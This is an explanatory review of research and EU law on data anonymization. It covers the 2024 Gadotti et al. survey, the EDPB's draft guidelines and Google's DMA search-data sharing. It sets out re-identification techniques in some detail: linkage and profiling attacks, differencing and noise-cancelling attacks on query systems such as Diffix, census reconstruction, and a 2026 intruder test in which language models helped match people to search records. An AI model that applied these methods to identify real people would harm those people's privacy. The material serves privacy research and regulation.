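# "Anonymization: The imperfect science of using data while preserving privacy": the 2024 review by Gadotti, Rocher, Houssiau, Creţu and de Montjoye

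## What the review covers and what counts as anonymous

Anonymization means processing personal data until nobody can identify a person from the result. Statistical offices, hospitals, phone operators and technology companies rely on it when they want others to analyse their data without exposing the people in it. For example, researchers have used mobile phone records to estimate how many people an earthquake displaced, which does not require anyone's name. But someone could misuse the same records to find out where a particular person sleeps.

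*Anonymization: The imperfect science of using data while preserving privacy* reviews the methods that data holders use to anonymize data and the attacks that have defeated them. Andrea Gadotti, Luc Rocher, Florimond Houssiau, Ana-Maria Creţu and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye published it in *Science Advances* on 17 July 2024. They came from Imperial College London, the University of Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and EPFL in Lausanne. They wrote for researchers in the field and newcomers to it, and hoped that policy-makers, regulators and practitioners would use the article as a reference.

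The review's main finding is that changing individual records, the traditional method, does not protect people in modern datasets without making the data too inaccurate. Publishing only aggregates, such as statistics or trained models, is safer, though these can also reveal personal information. The review advises data holders to combine formal mathematical methods with testing against realistic attacks, and to consider the setting in which others will use the data.

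The article is a narrative survey. The authors give no search procedure or inclusion criteria, so the reader has to trust their selection. They draw mostly on computer science since the late 1990s and refer readers elsewhere for the statistical literature on masking records and for a full account of the legal debate. They assume a trusted "data curator", a single party that holds the original records, processes them and passes the result to analysts it does not trust. They only mention systems designed so that no single party sees all the records. They use "privacy" to mean the confidentiality of one person's data, which leaves out people's control over how others use their information.

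Gadotti and colleagues also take part in the debates they describe. Fifteen of the review's 264 references share an author with it, and most of these present attacks or measure how easily people can be identified. They are a small but important part of the attack literature. Gadotti and colleagues twice report that later work rebutted a criticism of re-identification research, and both rebuttals came from members of their own team.

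### The basic terms

Suppose a hospital has a table with one row per patient, listing name, sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis. If the hospital deletes the names, or replaces each with a random code, it has pseudonymized the table. Each row still describes one real patient, and someone who knows a patient's birthday and address may be able to find the row. Date of birth is a quasi-identifier here, an attribute that an outsider might know and use to find a record. A linkage attack matches a nameless record to a named one about the same person.

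The hospital could go further and alter the rows. It could replace birth dates with decades, swap values between patients, add random noise or leave out unusual cases. Gadotti and colleagues call this record-level de-identification, and its best-known standard is k-anonymity, under which every record must share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. (US privacy laws use "de-identification" differently, for roughly what European law means by anonymization.)

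The hospital could instead release no rows, only results computed across many patients. The authors call these aggregate data, a term they use broadly to include published statistics, answers from a query system, trained machine learning models and fully synthetic data, meaning artificial records drawn from a model of the real ones. They admit that the boundary between aggregate data and rows is informal. If someone can rebuild the original rows from a large enough set of counts, it is hard to say how the counts differ from the rows.

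An adversary is anyone with access to the released data who tries to learn about a person in it. Whatever the adversary already knows is called auxiliary information. In attacks on individual records, this usually means facts about the target, such as a birthday. Attacks on aggregates often also need data about other people, such as a second dataset with a similar make-up. Researchers who propose an attack therefore start from an adversary model, which sets out the adversary's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Much of the disagreement in the field is about whether the assumed adversary is realistic.

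Protecting privacy makes data less accurate. A table of birth decades exposes patients less than a table of birth dates, but nobody can use it to study how birth month affects a disease. Gadotti and colleagues organise the whole review around this privacy-utility trade-off. In their view it never disappears, but a badly chosen technique can make it much worse than necessary.

The risk of re-identification depends largely on how much the data contain about each person. The hospital table is structured data with few columns, the kind for which statisticians designed most record-level techniques. High-dimensional data hold many facts per person: location traces, card payments, browsing histories, messages, photographs, or tables with a great many columns. Such data are harder to anonymize for two reasons. The curator can't tell which facts an adversary might know, since a neighbour could have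 seen any purchase in a shopping history. Fewer people also share the same combination of attributes. Two sexes, 80 years of birth dates and 1,000 postcodes allow about 58 million combinations, far more than the population of most cities, and each further attribute multiplies the number. The amount of data held about each person has grown greatly since the first US census, which asked four questions in 1790. The data broker Acxiom claims to hold about 1,500 pieces of information per consumer.

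### The legal test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. An organisation can generally keep such data indefinitely, use them for any purpose and share them with anyone, without the consent of the people they came from. A loose definition of "anonymous" would therefore make the law easy to avoid.

Recital 26, in the preamble to the GDPR, defines anonymous information as information that does not relate to an "identified or identifiable natural person". Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Gadotti and colleagues use "reasonably likely to be used" as their guide to which attacks matter.

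*EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a note by the law firm Sidley, distinguishes two views on whose means of re-identification count. On the absolute approach, data are personal if any third party could re-identify someone. On the relative approach, whether data are personal depends on whether the party in question could realistically do so.

In 2024 Gadotti and colleagues wrote, without qualification, that pseudonymous data stay within the scope of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice has since added a qualification, in a case about the failed bank Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failed banks, resolved it in 2017, gathered comments from the shareholders affected and passed them to the firm Deloitte. William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* recounts that Deloitte received only coded responses, while the SRB kept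 the information that linked codes to people. The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned the transfer, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for EU institutions, found against the SRB.

The Court took the relative approach in its *EDPS v SRB* judgment of 4 September 2025. Pseudonymization can, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, so the same comments could be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte. The SRB still lost on its duty to inform the shareholders, because that duty arises when the data is collected. The SRB could identify the people concerned at that point, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could.

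### The draft European guidelines

National data protection authorities in the EU act together through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in draft on 7 July, apply the ruling and update a 2014 opinion. The board interprets identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, with or without a name. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of this must be "insignificant in reality" for everyone in the dataset, though it need not be zero. If an adversary can reliably pick out even one person, the whole dataset falls under the GDPR unless the holder handles the personal part separately.

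The board tests this with three criteria. According to Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?*, these are essentially the 2014 criteria renamed, with a much more detailed test for inference.

A dataset meets No Record Isolation if no combination of attribute values in it is unique to one person. The data holder can generally check this using only the dataset. The more attributes a record has, the more likely it is to be unique, so nearly any high-dimensional dataset of individual records will fail this test.

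According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the No Linkage criterion depends on whether a record matches one in another dataset that relates, "with certainty or high likelihood", to the same individual. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the board's example of a board game shop that strips direct identifiers from its purchase records. Some customers log the games they own on a public website. If the shop's records match entries there, the data fail the No Linkage criterion.

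The No Inference criterion covers conclusions about a person, and it applies to aggregates as well as records. Data fail it only if they allow an inference that is both specific and meaningful. A specific inference is about one identified or identifiable person. A meaningful inference must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data being tested, and not be obtainable from general knowledge or facts about the population at large. If a bank learns from an anonymized set of old loans that people with certain attributes tend to default, and applies this to a new applicant, it has inferred something about the applicant. The loan data can still pass because the applicant was never in them.

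The EDPB also states the idea formally. Let D be the original dataset, A the anonymization process and A(D) its output. Let D′ be a copy of D without John Smith's data. If an inference about Smith works in the same way from A(D) and A(D′), it cannot depend on his data and does not count against the release. An inference that works only from A(D) does depend on his data. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an output, is based on the same comparison.

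A data holder can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the contextual approach, the holder works out who might obtain the data, including hackers and accidental recipients, and what each of them could realistically do. Under the simplified approach, the holder ignores these differences and checks whether re-identification is possible in theory. In one of the board's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them make up a team with a salary bill of €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. The published figure therefore fails No Inference under the simplified approach, but under the contextual approach it fails only for people who are reasonably likely to get hold of the internal report.

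The contextual approach reflects the actual legal standard, but an assessor using it may overlook what somebody can do and wrongly declare the data anonymous. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, gives genomic data as a hard case. A data holder can exclude a person's relatives as recipients, but the relatives' genetic information may still help someone else identify that person in the dataset. The simplified approach errs on the side of caution. It is meant for data holders' convenience, and third parties cannot use it to prove that a company is processing personal data. The board suggests that a holder might start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if the simplified approach reveals a weakness.

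If the data pass all three criteria, on either approach, the holder can treat them as anonymous. Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the holder has to analyze them further. When records are unique, the holder checks whether that uniqueness lets anyone single out a real person. PPC Land reports the board's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing ties a set to an identifiable person, so the data can still count as anonymous. When records link to another dataset, the holder checks whether the link identifies someone directly. If it does not, the holder applies the three criteria again to the combined information.

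The EDPB's draft is still provisional. The board took comments until 30 October 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Sidley expects the final version to keep much of the draft, as the board's final versions usually do. The GDPR itself may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative definition of personal data, with a clause under which data do not become personal for a holder merely because a later recipient can identify people. PPC Land reports that the board and the EDPS objected in February 2026. They argued that the clause contradicts *EDPS v SRB*, because the Court found that otherwise anonymous data can become personal when a holder makes them available to someone able to identify people.

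### Formalists and pragmatists

An older dispute among researchers underlies the legal question. Gadotti and colleagues describe it with labels from the legal scholars Rubinstein and Hartzog. Formalists want rigorous definitions of privacy and general models of the adversary that hold more or less regardless of who receives the data. Pragmatists think anonymization can work only if one also considers the data's context, including contracts that forbid re-identification, access controls and other security measures.

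The formalists' best argument is that nobody can list what an adversary knows, let alone what will be public in ten years. A promise that depends on the recipient's good conduct gives little protection once the data leak. If the guarantee is a property of the method, it holds wherever anyone uses the method. It is also far easier to prove things about methods than about real-world situations.

Pragmatists can reply that a standard meant to protect against every conceivable adversary rules out releases that nobody minds. Local election results, for example, are exact counts, so if a candidate receives no votes, everyone learns that the candidate's partner did not vote for them. Yet few people would want data protection law to cover election results.

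Computer scientists Cohen and Nissim tried to join the two views by turning the GDPR's idea of "singling out" into a mathematical definition, but they ran into the same difficulty. Under their definition, a method fails if an adversary can, with a higher probability than a suitable baseline, write a description that fits exactly one person in the original data. Gadotti and colleagues value the result but note that some of the proofs assume the adversary fully knows the distribution behind the data, and that a successful description may be too artificial to harm anyone. They aim for a balanced position, but on the legal question they end up nearer the pragmatists, because they ask which means are "reasonably likely to be used", and that depends on circumstances.

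In its draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) refuses to treat a contractual ban on re-identification as a legal prohibition. Contracts may only complement technical measures, because the parties can revise or ignore them. Even an actual legal prohibition loses its weight where there is evidence that the people concerned disregard it. The board also warns against relying on an adversary's lack of motive, and expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of attacks.

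The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) looks more lenient in a current case. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Google's parent company Alphabet must share search data, including queries and clicks, with rival search engines. Rijo (2026) reported in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the board had accepted anonymization backed by contracts, even though it called the click data highly unique. The board described the comments its chair sent to the Commission (Talus, 2026) as "highly contextual" and warned that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere. This is consistent with a contextual standard, but it gives other companies with similar data little guidance.

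## Individual records: why removing names and coarsening details fail

Rival search engines would receive Google's data as individual records, which Google has altered but not combined into statistics. Researchers have been identifying people in this kind of data since at least 1997, when the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a medical insurance dataset that contained no names. The public voter register listed each voter's name, date of birth, sex and postal code, and the insurance records also contained the last three. Sweeney looked up the governor's details in the register and searched for them in the insurance data, where they were enough to identify his medical record.

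### Linkage attacks

Gadotti and colleagues sort linkage attacks into three classes. Sweeney's attack was an exact match, in which the adversary looks for identical values in both datasets. This method is simple, but it assumes that the adversary knows the target is in the data. Otherwise, the matching record could belong to a stranger with the same attributes. It also assumes that the target's details agree in both datasets, so a typing error or a recent move can prevent a match.

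Robust matching tolerates such errors. Fellegi and Sunter described the general approach in 1969. The adversary computes a distance d(x, y) between each record x in one dataset and each record y in the other. The distance is small when the two records seem to belong to the same person. Under the simplest rule, two records match when d(x, y) is below a threshold σ. The adversary can also search for the pairing of all the records that fits best overall. Narayanan and Shmatikov used the same idea on a Netflix dataset and gave more weight to rare attributes, since an obscure film is more useful for identifying a viewer than a hit is.

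In a profiling attack, the two datasets can cover different periods. The adversary works out a person's habits, such as where their phone is at night and during the working day, and looks for the same habits in data from another year. Researchers have done this with location traces, smart meter readings and chess games. An adversary can also train a neural network to recognise people in one public dataset and use it on another with a similar make-up.

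All these attacks work because records are distinctive. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues proposed a measure of this called unicity, the fraction of people whose record is the only one in the dataset that contains all of a few points picked at random from it. In a location dataset covering 1.5 million people, four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of them.

Journalists and others have used linkage to identify people in real data releases. In 2019 the *New York Times* identified Donald Trump's tax records in supposedly anonymous data on top earners, although the US tax authority had released only a sample. A member of the clergy reportedly resigned after someone identified him in location data from the dating app Grindr.

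### k-anonymity

Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in response to her own attack. The curator decides which attributes are quasi-identifiers, then coarsens or deletes their values until every record matches at least k − 1 others on those attributes. An adversary who knows only those attributes faces at least k candidates and has at most a 1/k chance of guessing the right one. The European Medicines Agency uses a risk limit of 0.09, which corresponds to k = 11 (Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon, *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*).

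The guarantee does not survive several releases from the same data. Suppose a hospital has four patients and makes two releases, one for researchers who study age and one for researchers who study location:

| Patient | Age | Postcode | Diagnosis | Release A shows | Release B shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 34 | 1012 | diabetes | 30–39, diabetes | 1012, diabetes |
| Tom | 38 | 1013 | asthma | 30–39, asthma | 1013, asthma |
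| Ines | 45 | 1012 | epilepsy | 40–49, epilepsy | 1012, epilepsy |
| Paul | 47 | 1013 | migraine | 40–49, migraine | 1013, migraine |

Each release is 2-anonymous. A neighbour who knows Maria's age and postcode learns from Release A that she has diabetes or asthma, and from Release B that she has diabetes or epilepsy. Only diabetes fits both, so she must have it. This situation is common because most data holders release the same data more than once. Differential privacy accounts for repeated releases, since their privacy losses add up in a known way. If Tom also had diabetes, Release A alone would reveal Maria's diagnosis. Researchers call this a homogeneity attack.

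A second weakness is that the curator has to guess which attributes are quasi-identifiers, and missing a single one can undo the protection. One extra attribute made a large difference when Elliot and colleagues tried to find 50 people in the UK's Living Costs and Food Survey, starting from their addresses. According to d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), Elliot's team made one correct one-to-one match. When they also used a code for small geographic areas, 18 of their matches were correct. The freedom to choose quasi-identifiers also lets a company claim k-anonymity for a huge dataset by counting only a few columns.

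Cohen's minimality attack can work even when every attribute is treated as a quasi-identifier. It exploits the fact that anonymization software tries to change the data as little as possible. Suppose a 2-anonymous release shows two patients aged exactly 34 and three aged "30–39". An adversary can infer that none of those three is 34, which the coarsening should have hidden. If one were 34, the software could have shown that patient's exact age and still left the other two in a group of two. Cohen demonstrated an attack of this type on a real dataset in which no record was unique.

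Gadotti and colleagues think the loss of accuracy may be an even more serious problem. Fifteen yes-or-no attributes give 32,768 possible combinations, so many of a hospital's 10,000 patients will match nobody else until the curator blurs or deletes several attributes. Aggarwal analysed this in 2005 for 2-anonymity, about the weakest version of the standard. He found that several measures of the data's usefulness got much worse with as few as 10 to 15 quasi-identifiers, far fewer than the number of attributes in a shopping or location history. He reached a similar result for added noise in 2007.

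### The critics and the replies

Some specialists, among them Sánchez, Martínez, Domingo-Ferrer, Barth-Jones and El Emam, think the attack literature exaggerates the danger. They point out that the famous demonstrations used badly anonymized data. If a curator deletes the names from a location dataset but leaves every coordinate intact, a successful attack on it is weak evidence that data coarsened by a competent statistician is also vulnerable. They also object that someone who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the population, and so isn't necessarily identified. If a survey covers one person in a hundred and includes only one 52-year-old beekeeper, there may be several others it missed. Unicity may also fall as datasets grow, so a figure for 1.5 million people might not hold for 60 million.

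Two later studies counter the statistical points. Rocher and colleagues (2019) showed that a small sample is enough to estimate accurately how likely a given record is to be unique in the whole population. An adversary can therefore work out which matches to trust, so releasing only a sample protects people much less than its defenders thought. Farzanehfar and colleagues (2021) found that the unicity of location data declines slowly as the dataset grows and stays high in large datasets.

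Neither study addresses the complaint about badly anonymized data. Aggarwal's result is a better response, since it suggests that proper protection would have removed most of the data's value. The critics have not solved that problem for high-dimensional records. Unicity, however, assumes that the adversary's facts are correct, because researchers draw the points from the records themselves. Real adversaries have patchier information, and the only way to find out how much this hinders them is to attempt an actual attack.

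The results of such trials vary. D'Entremont and colleagues cite a test by Branson and colleagues, who spent 170 hours trying to identify 500 patients in an anonymized clinical study report. They found six suspected matches and had little confidence in any of them. Elliot and colleagues did much better with the UK's Labour Force Survey. They knew that their 50 targets had taken part, and correctly matched six of them one-to-one using free sources. The number rose to 12 with commercial data, on which the team spent about £13 per target.

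### Google's search data

Search histories are hard to anonymize. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million queries from some 650,000 users, with codes in place of their identifiers, and journalists identified one woman from her searches.

The Digital Markets Act requires Google to anonymize its search data without making the data much less useful to rivals. Google's first solution, which resembled k-anonymity, included a query only if more than 30 signed-in users worldwide had entered exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026) reports that this removed 90 to 100% of unique queries and 30 to 40% of total query volume, and that rivals found the rest of little use. Gadotti and colleagues would have predicted this trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

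The European Commission proposed a different method in April 2026 and adopted a stricter version on 16 July. Google must remove account names, IP addresses, exact times and unusually long queries, as well as any query containing a term that 50 or fewer signed-in users have searched for. It may release at most three related queries together, so nobody receives a user's history. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, each user must also be in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language. The April draft required 50. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment, not try to identify anyone, and pass regular audits.

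The Commission's method keeps many more queries because it checks terms one at a time. "Best climbing gym Vienna 2026" survives if enough people have searched for each part. Lison and colleagues, writing about the April draft, objected that common words can still form a combination that only one person typed. They would apply k-anonymity to the query and its metadata together, and would coarsen or swap details where possible instead of deleting records. The July version still checks terms separately, so their objection still applies. But their proposal has to deal with Cohen's attack and the loss of accuracy that Aggarwal described. Wolters Kluwer's article argues the opposite, that a query may be unique simply because language is varied, which doesn't reveal who typed it.

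Google says it has broken the Commission's method. In May 2026 its scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii said "our red team managed to re-identify users in less than two hours", as The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* (2026) reported. A red team attacks a system to test it. According to the Commission's decision, as described by D'Entremont and colleagues, this team of 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts worked for at least two months. It had one week of Irish data, processed according to the April draft, and reported identifying several people. The Commission disputed that the tests were realistic but tightened several measures in response.

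Google's claim deserves some caution because the company hadn't published its method when Wolters Kluwer's article appeared, and it would rather not share the data at all. But Brave, which runs a rival search engine, also told TechRadar that the data under the proposed rules were not "provably anonymous".

### The November intruder test

D'Entremont and colleagues tested data prepared under the July rules. For three weeks in October and November 2026, six people searched records from six countries covering March to August. They started mostly from public programmes of conferences and sports events, which show who was in a given region in a given week. A visitor who looks up library hours in a distant home town or logs in to an employer's website may stand out from the locals. The team proposed matches, and Alphabet checked them against the accounts behind the searches.

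The team targeted 98,501 people and submitted 1,972 suspected matches. Alphabet confirmed 93 of them, rejected 1,118 and could not settle the other 761, often because the user had not signed in. The team thus re-identified 0.094% of its targets. Each confirmed match took about three hours of work, or €105 at average EU labour costs, which the authors do not expect to deter anyone.

The team automated much of the work with language models, using Claude and ChatGPT to help compile profiles from the web and Gemini to compare these with the search records. When people reviewed Gemini's suggestions before submission, the team identified 0.045% of targets, and 11.3% of the suggestions that Alphabet could check were right. Without that review, the team identified more targets (0.122%), but a smaller share of the suggestions that Alphabet could check were right (5.2%). The time per match fell from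 over five hours to about three as the team automated its work, although the team was also gaining experience.

The authors call the risk insignificant because 0.094% is below their threshold of 0.47%, which they derived as follows. The strictest limit they found in existing standards for sensitive data that are not public is a 5% risk. They assumed that errors in the data would spoil 10% of matches and that only 23% of the rest could be verified. Multiplying 5% by 0.9 and 0.23 gives about 1%. They then assumed a 30% chance that a recipient attacks the data despite the rules and a 12.6% chance of a breach, a figure taken from US health data. If V is the share of people that attackers could identify, the condition is

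1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V) ≤ 0.01,

which gives a V of about 2.35%. Dividing this among five independent teams of attackers leaves roughly 0.47% for each.

Most of these numbers are judgments, but the result does not depend much on how much one trusts contracts. If recipients were certain to attack, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 0.18%, still above the measured rate. The result depends more on the unsettled matches. If all 761 were correct, which is very unlikely, the rate would be 0.87%, well over the threshold. If they were correct as often as the matches that Alphabet could settle, the rate would be about 0.15%. The number of attackers also matters, since with 25 teams the threshold falls to the measured rate.

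A low average does not settle the legal question, because the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wants the risk to be insignificant for everyone in the dataset. In one Belgian district, Mechelen, the rate was 0.67%. The best argument for the Commission's position is that an attacker without access to Google's accounts could not have told the 93 correct matches from the many wrong ones.

The test also left out several kinds of attack. For ethical reasons, the team did not look for friends or relatives, whose habits an adversary may know well. It had none of the search logs or advertising data that a rival search engine holds, although the rules forbid recipients to combine these with Google's data. It did not check how often Google's software misses a name, and it did not test the EDPB's third criterion, inference. Attacks that started from a search record and looked for its author produced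 only two suspected matches, too few for Alphabet to check. The Commission's rules protect only the people who search, as Talus confirmed for the EDPB, and not the people whose names others type into Google. The GDPR therefore still applies to the dataset.

Alphabet paid for the study, hosted the data and verified the matches, but the authors state that it had no other role. The low rate does not help Alphabet, which appealed against the Commission's decision in September, arguing that the anonymization is insufficient (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Some of the authors work for Woodway Assurance (2026), which wrote in the headline of its announcement of the study that the Commission's measures "need to be updated". The authors also include El Emam, one of the critics of re-identification research, and Stalla-Bourdillon,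 who had co-written the criticism of the April draft.

On balance, the case supports the review's verdict on high-dimensional records. The Commission did not find a way to anonymize search histories, and instead had Google cut them into fragments of up to three queries. It still relies on contracts and audits for the remaining risk. However, the low rate in the intruder test suggests that altered records can be fairly safe when each contains very little about a person, at least against strangers using public sources.

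### Enforcement

Gadotti and colleagues found few enforcement actions against weak de-identification. They mention a lawsuit by the US Federal Trade Commission against the data broker Kochava over location data that could identify women who visit abortion clinics. More recently, Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that was not anonymous, according to *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026). The fine shows that wrongly calling data anonymous can be expensive, but one case does not show that regulators now check such claims routinely.

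## Query systems, published statistics, trained models and synthetic data

A hospital can prevent linkage attacks by keeping its records private and releasing only aggregates, since nobody can match a count of 312 diabetics to a name. But every aggregate depends on the records, so an adversary who collects enough aggregates can sometimes infer what the records contain.

In a membership inference attack, the adversary works out whether a person's record was in the original data. This alone can be harmful, for example if the data came from a clinic for a stigmatized disease. In an attribute inference attack, the adversary works out a sensitive value in the person's record, such as a diagnosis. In a reconstruction attack, the adversary rebuilds some or all of the original records and can then try to link them to names, just as they could if the curator had released the records.

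Attacks are easier when the adversary can choose the aggregates. A data query system answers whatever analysts ask, so an adversary can design queries to expose one person. When a statistical office publishes fixed tables or a company releases a trained model, the adversary can use only what was released.

### Query systems

Gadotti and colleagues give the example of a city that lets researchers query data on its residents, including whether each one owns property. A researcher is interested in a man born on 1 January 1984 who lives in postcode 00187, and is confident that nobody else fits this description. The researcher asks how many men with that birth date and postcode own property. The answer is 1 if the man does and 0 if he doesn't.

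The city could refuse any query that selects fewer than five people, but the researcher can get around this with two larger queries. Suppose the city reports that 41,203 residents own property, and that 41,202 of them are not men born on that date in that postcode. The difference of 1 shows that the man owns property. This is called a differencing attack. Matthews and colleagues examined 35 web systems through which US states share health data and found that nine were vulnerable to it.

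Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that refusals can also leak information. Suppose a street has five residents and the researcher knows that four of them own property. If the city answers a query about property owners on that street, the fifth resident must own property too. If it refuses, only four residents matched, so the fifth does not own property.

Adding random noise to the answers can hide a difference of 1, but Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that a little noise is not enough. Suppose each of n people has a secret value of 0 or 1. The adversary picks many random groups and asks for the sum of the values in each. Every answer is off by at most E. The adversary then looks for a list of n zeros and ones whose sums are within E of all the answers. The real data are one such list. A list that is wrong about many people will typically miss the true sum of a random group by something on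 the order of √n. If E is much smaller than that, some answer will rule the list out, so any list that fits all the answers is almost identical to the real data. For a million people √n is 1,000, so noise of a few units per answer gives no real protection against someone who can ask enough questions. However, the attack requires queries about arbitrary groups of people, which many real systems do not allow directly.

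Dwork and Roth later expressed such results as the "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery": "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy in a spectacular way". This explains why ad hoc fixes keep failing. A minimum group size blocks one way of combining answers, but the answers still contain enough information to work out individual records, so an adversary can look for another combination. To protect people, the curator has to give fewer or less accurate answers.

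Diffix, a commercial system proposed in 2017, was meant to avoid this choice. Its makers, the company Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, offered unlimited queries with little noise. An analyst can average out ordinary noise by repeating a query, so Diffix used "sticky" noise, which stays the same each time. For every condition in a query, it added two random numbers. The static one depended only on the condition, while the dynamic one also depended on which people the whole query selected.

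Diffix's dynamic noise could reveal private information about individuals. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) considers an adversary who knows five attributes that single out a man, Bob, and wants to know whether he has HIV. The adversary asks how many people match four of the attributes and are HIV-negative, then repeats the query but counts only people who differ from Bob on the fifth attribute. If Bob has HIV, neither query includes him, so both select the same people and most of the noise cancels out when the adversary subtracts one answer from the other. If Bob does not have HIV, only the first query includes him. Because the two groups differ, Diffix uses different dynamic noise for every condition, and the difference between the answers has a variance of 12 instead of 2. The adversary repeats this with other attributes and checks how widely the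 differences vary.

The team then refined the attack with dummy conditions, such as "age at least 15" for a 23-year-old, which change the noise but not the people selected. On four datasets, the refined attack revealed the secret value for 87 to 97% of the people targeted. It worked equally well when the team replaced the secret values in one dataset with random ones, so it was not just exploiting correlations. A version designed to use fewer queries needed at most 32 per person, but it could target only 55% of people.

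Diffix's makers replied to the original attack that real datasets rarely met its assumptions. The refined attack weakened this defence because it checks whether its assumptions hold while running. The makers patched Diffix several times and eventually cut its query language to little more than simple counts. Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2022), in *Diffix Elm*, write that no known set of queries breaks the stricter mode of this simplified version. They also note that reports of malicious re-identification of anonymized data are rare. But they concede that Diffix "ultimately failed to achieve widespread use", which they blame on its complexity.

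Experts can take months to find such attacks by hand. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) automated the search. The software creates thousands of datasets similar to the real one, gives the target a random secret value in each, and runs sets of 100 queries on them. It trains a classifier to predict the secret value from the answers, then keeps the query sets that work best, changes them slightly and tries again, for up to 200 rounds. Against Diffix, the resulting attacks were right 78 to 80% of the time, compared with 73 to 77% for the best manual attack and 50% for guessing. Against TableBuilder, the Australian statistics office's tool for census data, they were right about 85% of the time, compared with 57 to 78% for the best manual attack. QuerySnout only handles simple counting queries, so it could miss weaknesses in systems that allow other kinds.

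Gadotti and colleagues suggest that curators require analysts to authenticate themselves and log every query to detect possible attacks. Curators can also search old logs when somebody discovers a new attack. Limiting the number of queries helps less than one might expect, since QuerySnout was still right 69% of the time against Diffix with only ten queries. Logs won't catch every attacker either, because a patient one can spread an attack over months and mix it with ordinary queries.

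### Published statistics

Published statistics can leak if there are enough of them. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that the results of a genetic study could reveal who had taken part. Such studies reported how common each genetic variant was among the participants, at a very large number of positions in the genome. The adversary needs the target's genetic profile and the same frequencies for a reference population. At each position j, let yⱼ be the target's value, mⱼ the frequency in the study and pⱼ the frequency in the reference population. The adversary adds up

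|yⱼ − pⱼ| − |yⱼ − mⱼ|

over all positions. The total tends to be higher if the target took part, because each participant pulls the study's frequencies slightly towards their own values. A single position reveals almost nothing, but many thousands together can reveal a lot. Dwork and colleagues later proved that, for any fixed number of people and level of noise, membership inference becomes possible once the curator releases enough frequencies.

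The danger is often smaller for other kinds of statistics. Attacks can weaken quickly once the data cover more than a few thousand people, and many assume a very well-informed adversary. Pyrgelis and colleagues, for example, inferred membership from hourly counts of people at different places, but their adversary had location data on many other people. They also tested the attack only on the 10,000 most active of 4 million users. Bauer and Bindschaedler concluded that such assumptions can give a misleading picture of the risk, although the most vulnerable people are exposed even under realistic assumptions.

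### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census of 309 million people. Many of them described single census blocks, some of which had only one resident. The Bureau had swapped some households between locations to protect privacy, and assumed that combining people's records into tables would provide the remaining protection.

An adversary can look for a set of records that fits all the tables. Suppose a block has three residents. One table shows two women aged 30 to 34 and a man aged 65 or 66. Other tables show that one resident is Asian and that neither woman is. The man must be the Asian resident, so the adversary has his complete record.

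John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, reported that the Bureau had simulated such an attack using 6 billion of the statistics. He said that an adversary who linked the reconstructed records to commercial data could re-identify at least 17% of the population, or about 52 million people.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions were possible, each giving people different identities, and that an adversary could not tell which one was right. Francis, who also worked on Diffix, argued in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) that the adversary already had to know each person's name, address, age and sex, so the attack amounted to inferring race and ethnicity. Francis added that ordinary population statistics allowed better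 guesses. If 95 of a block's 100 residents are white, guessing "white" for everyone is right 95% of the time.

An attack therefore shows a leak only if it does better than guesses based on population patterns alone. The guess about the block would work just as well for a resident who never returned the census form, so it would not count against the tables under the EU's draft guidelines either.

A second attack addressed both objections. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct people's block, sex, age range, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an adversary can verify from published data alone that every reconstructed record matches the file behind the tables. Muralidhar's objection therefore fails for those blocks. The team then looked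 at 3.4 million people in those blocks whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. Guessing the most common combination would be wrong for all of them, but the attack inferred their race and ethnicity correctly 95% of the time.

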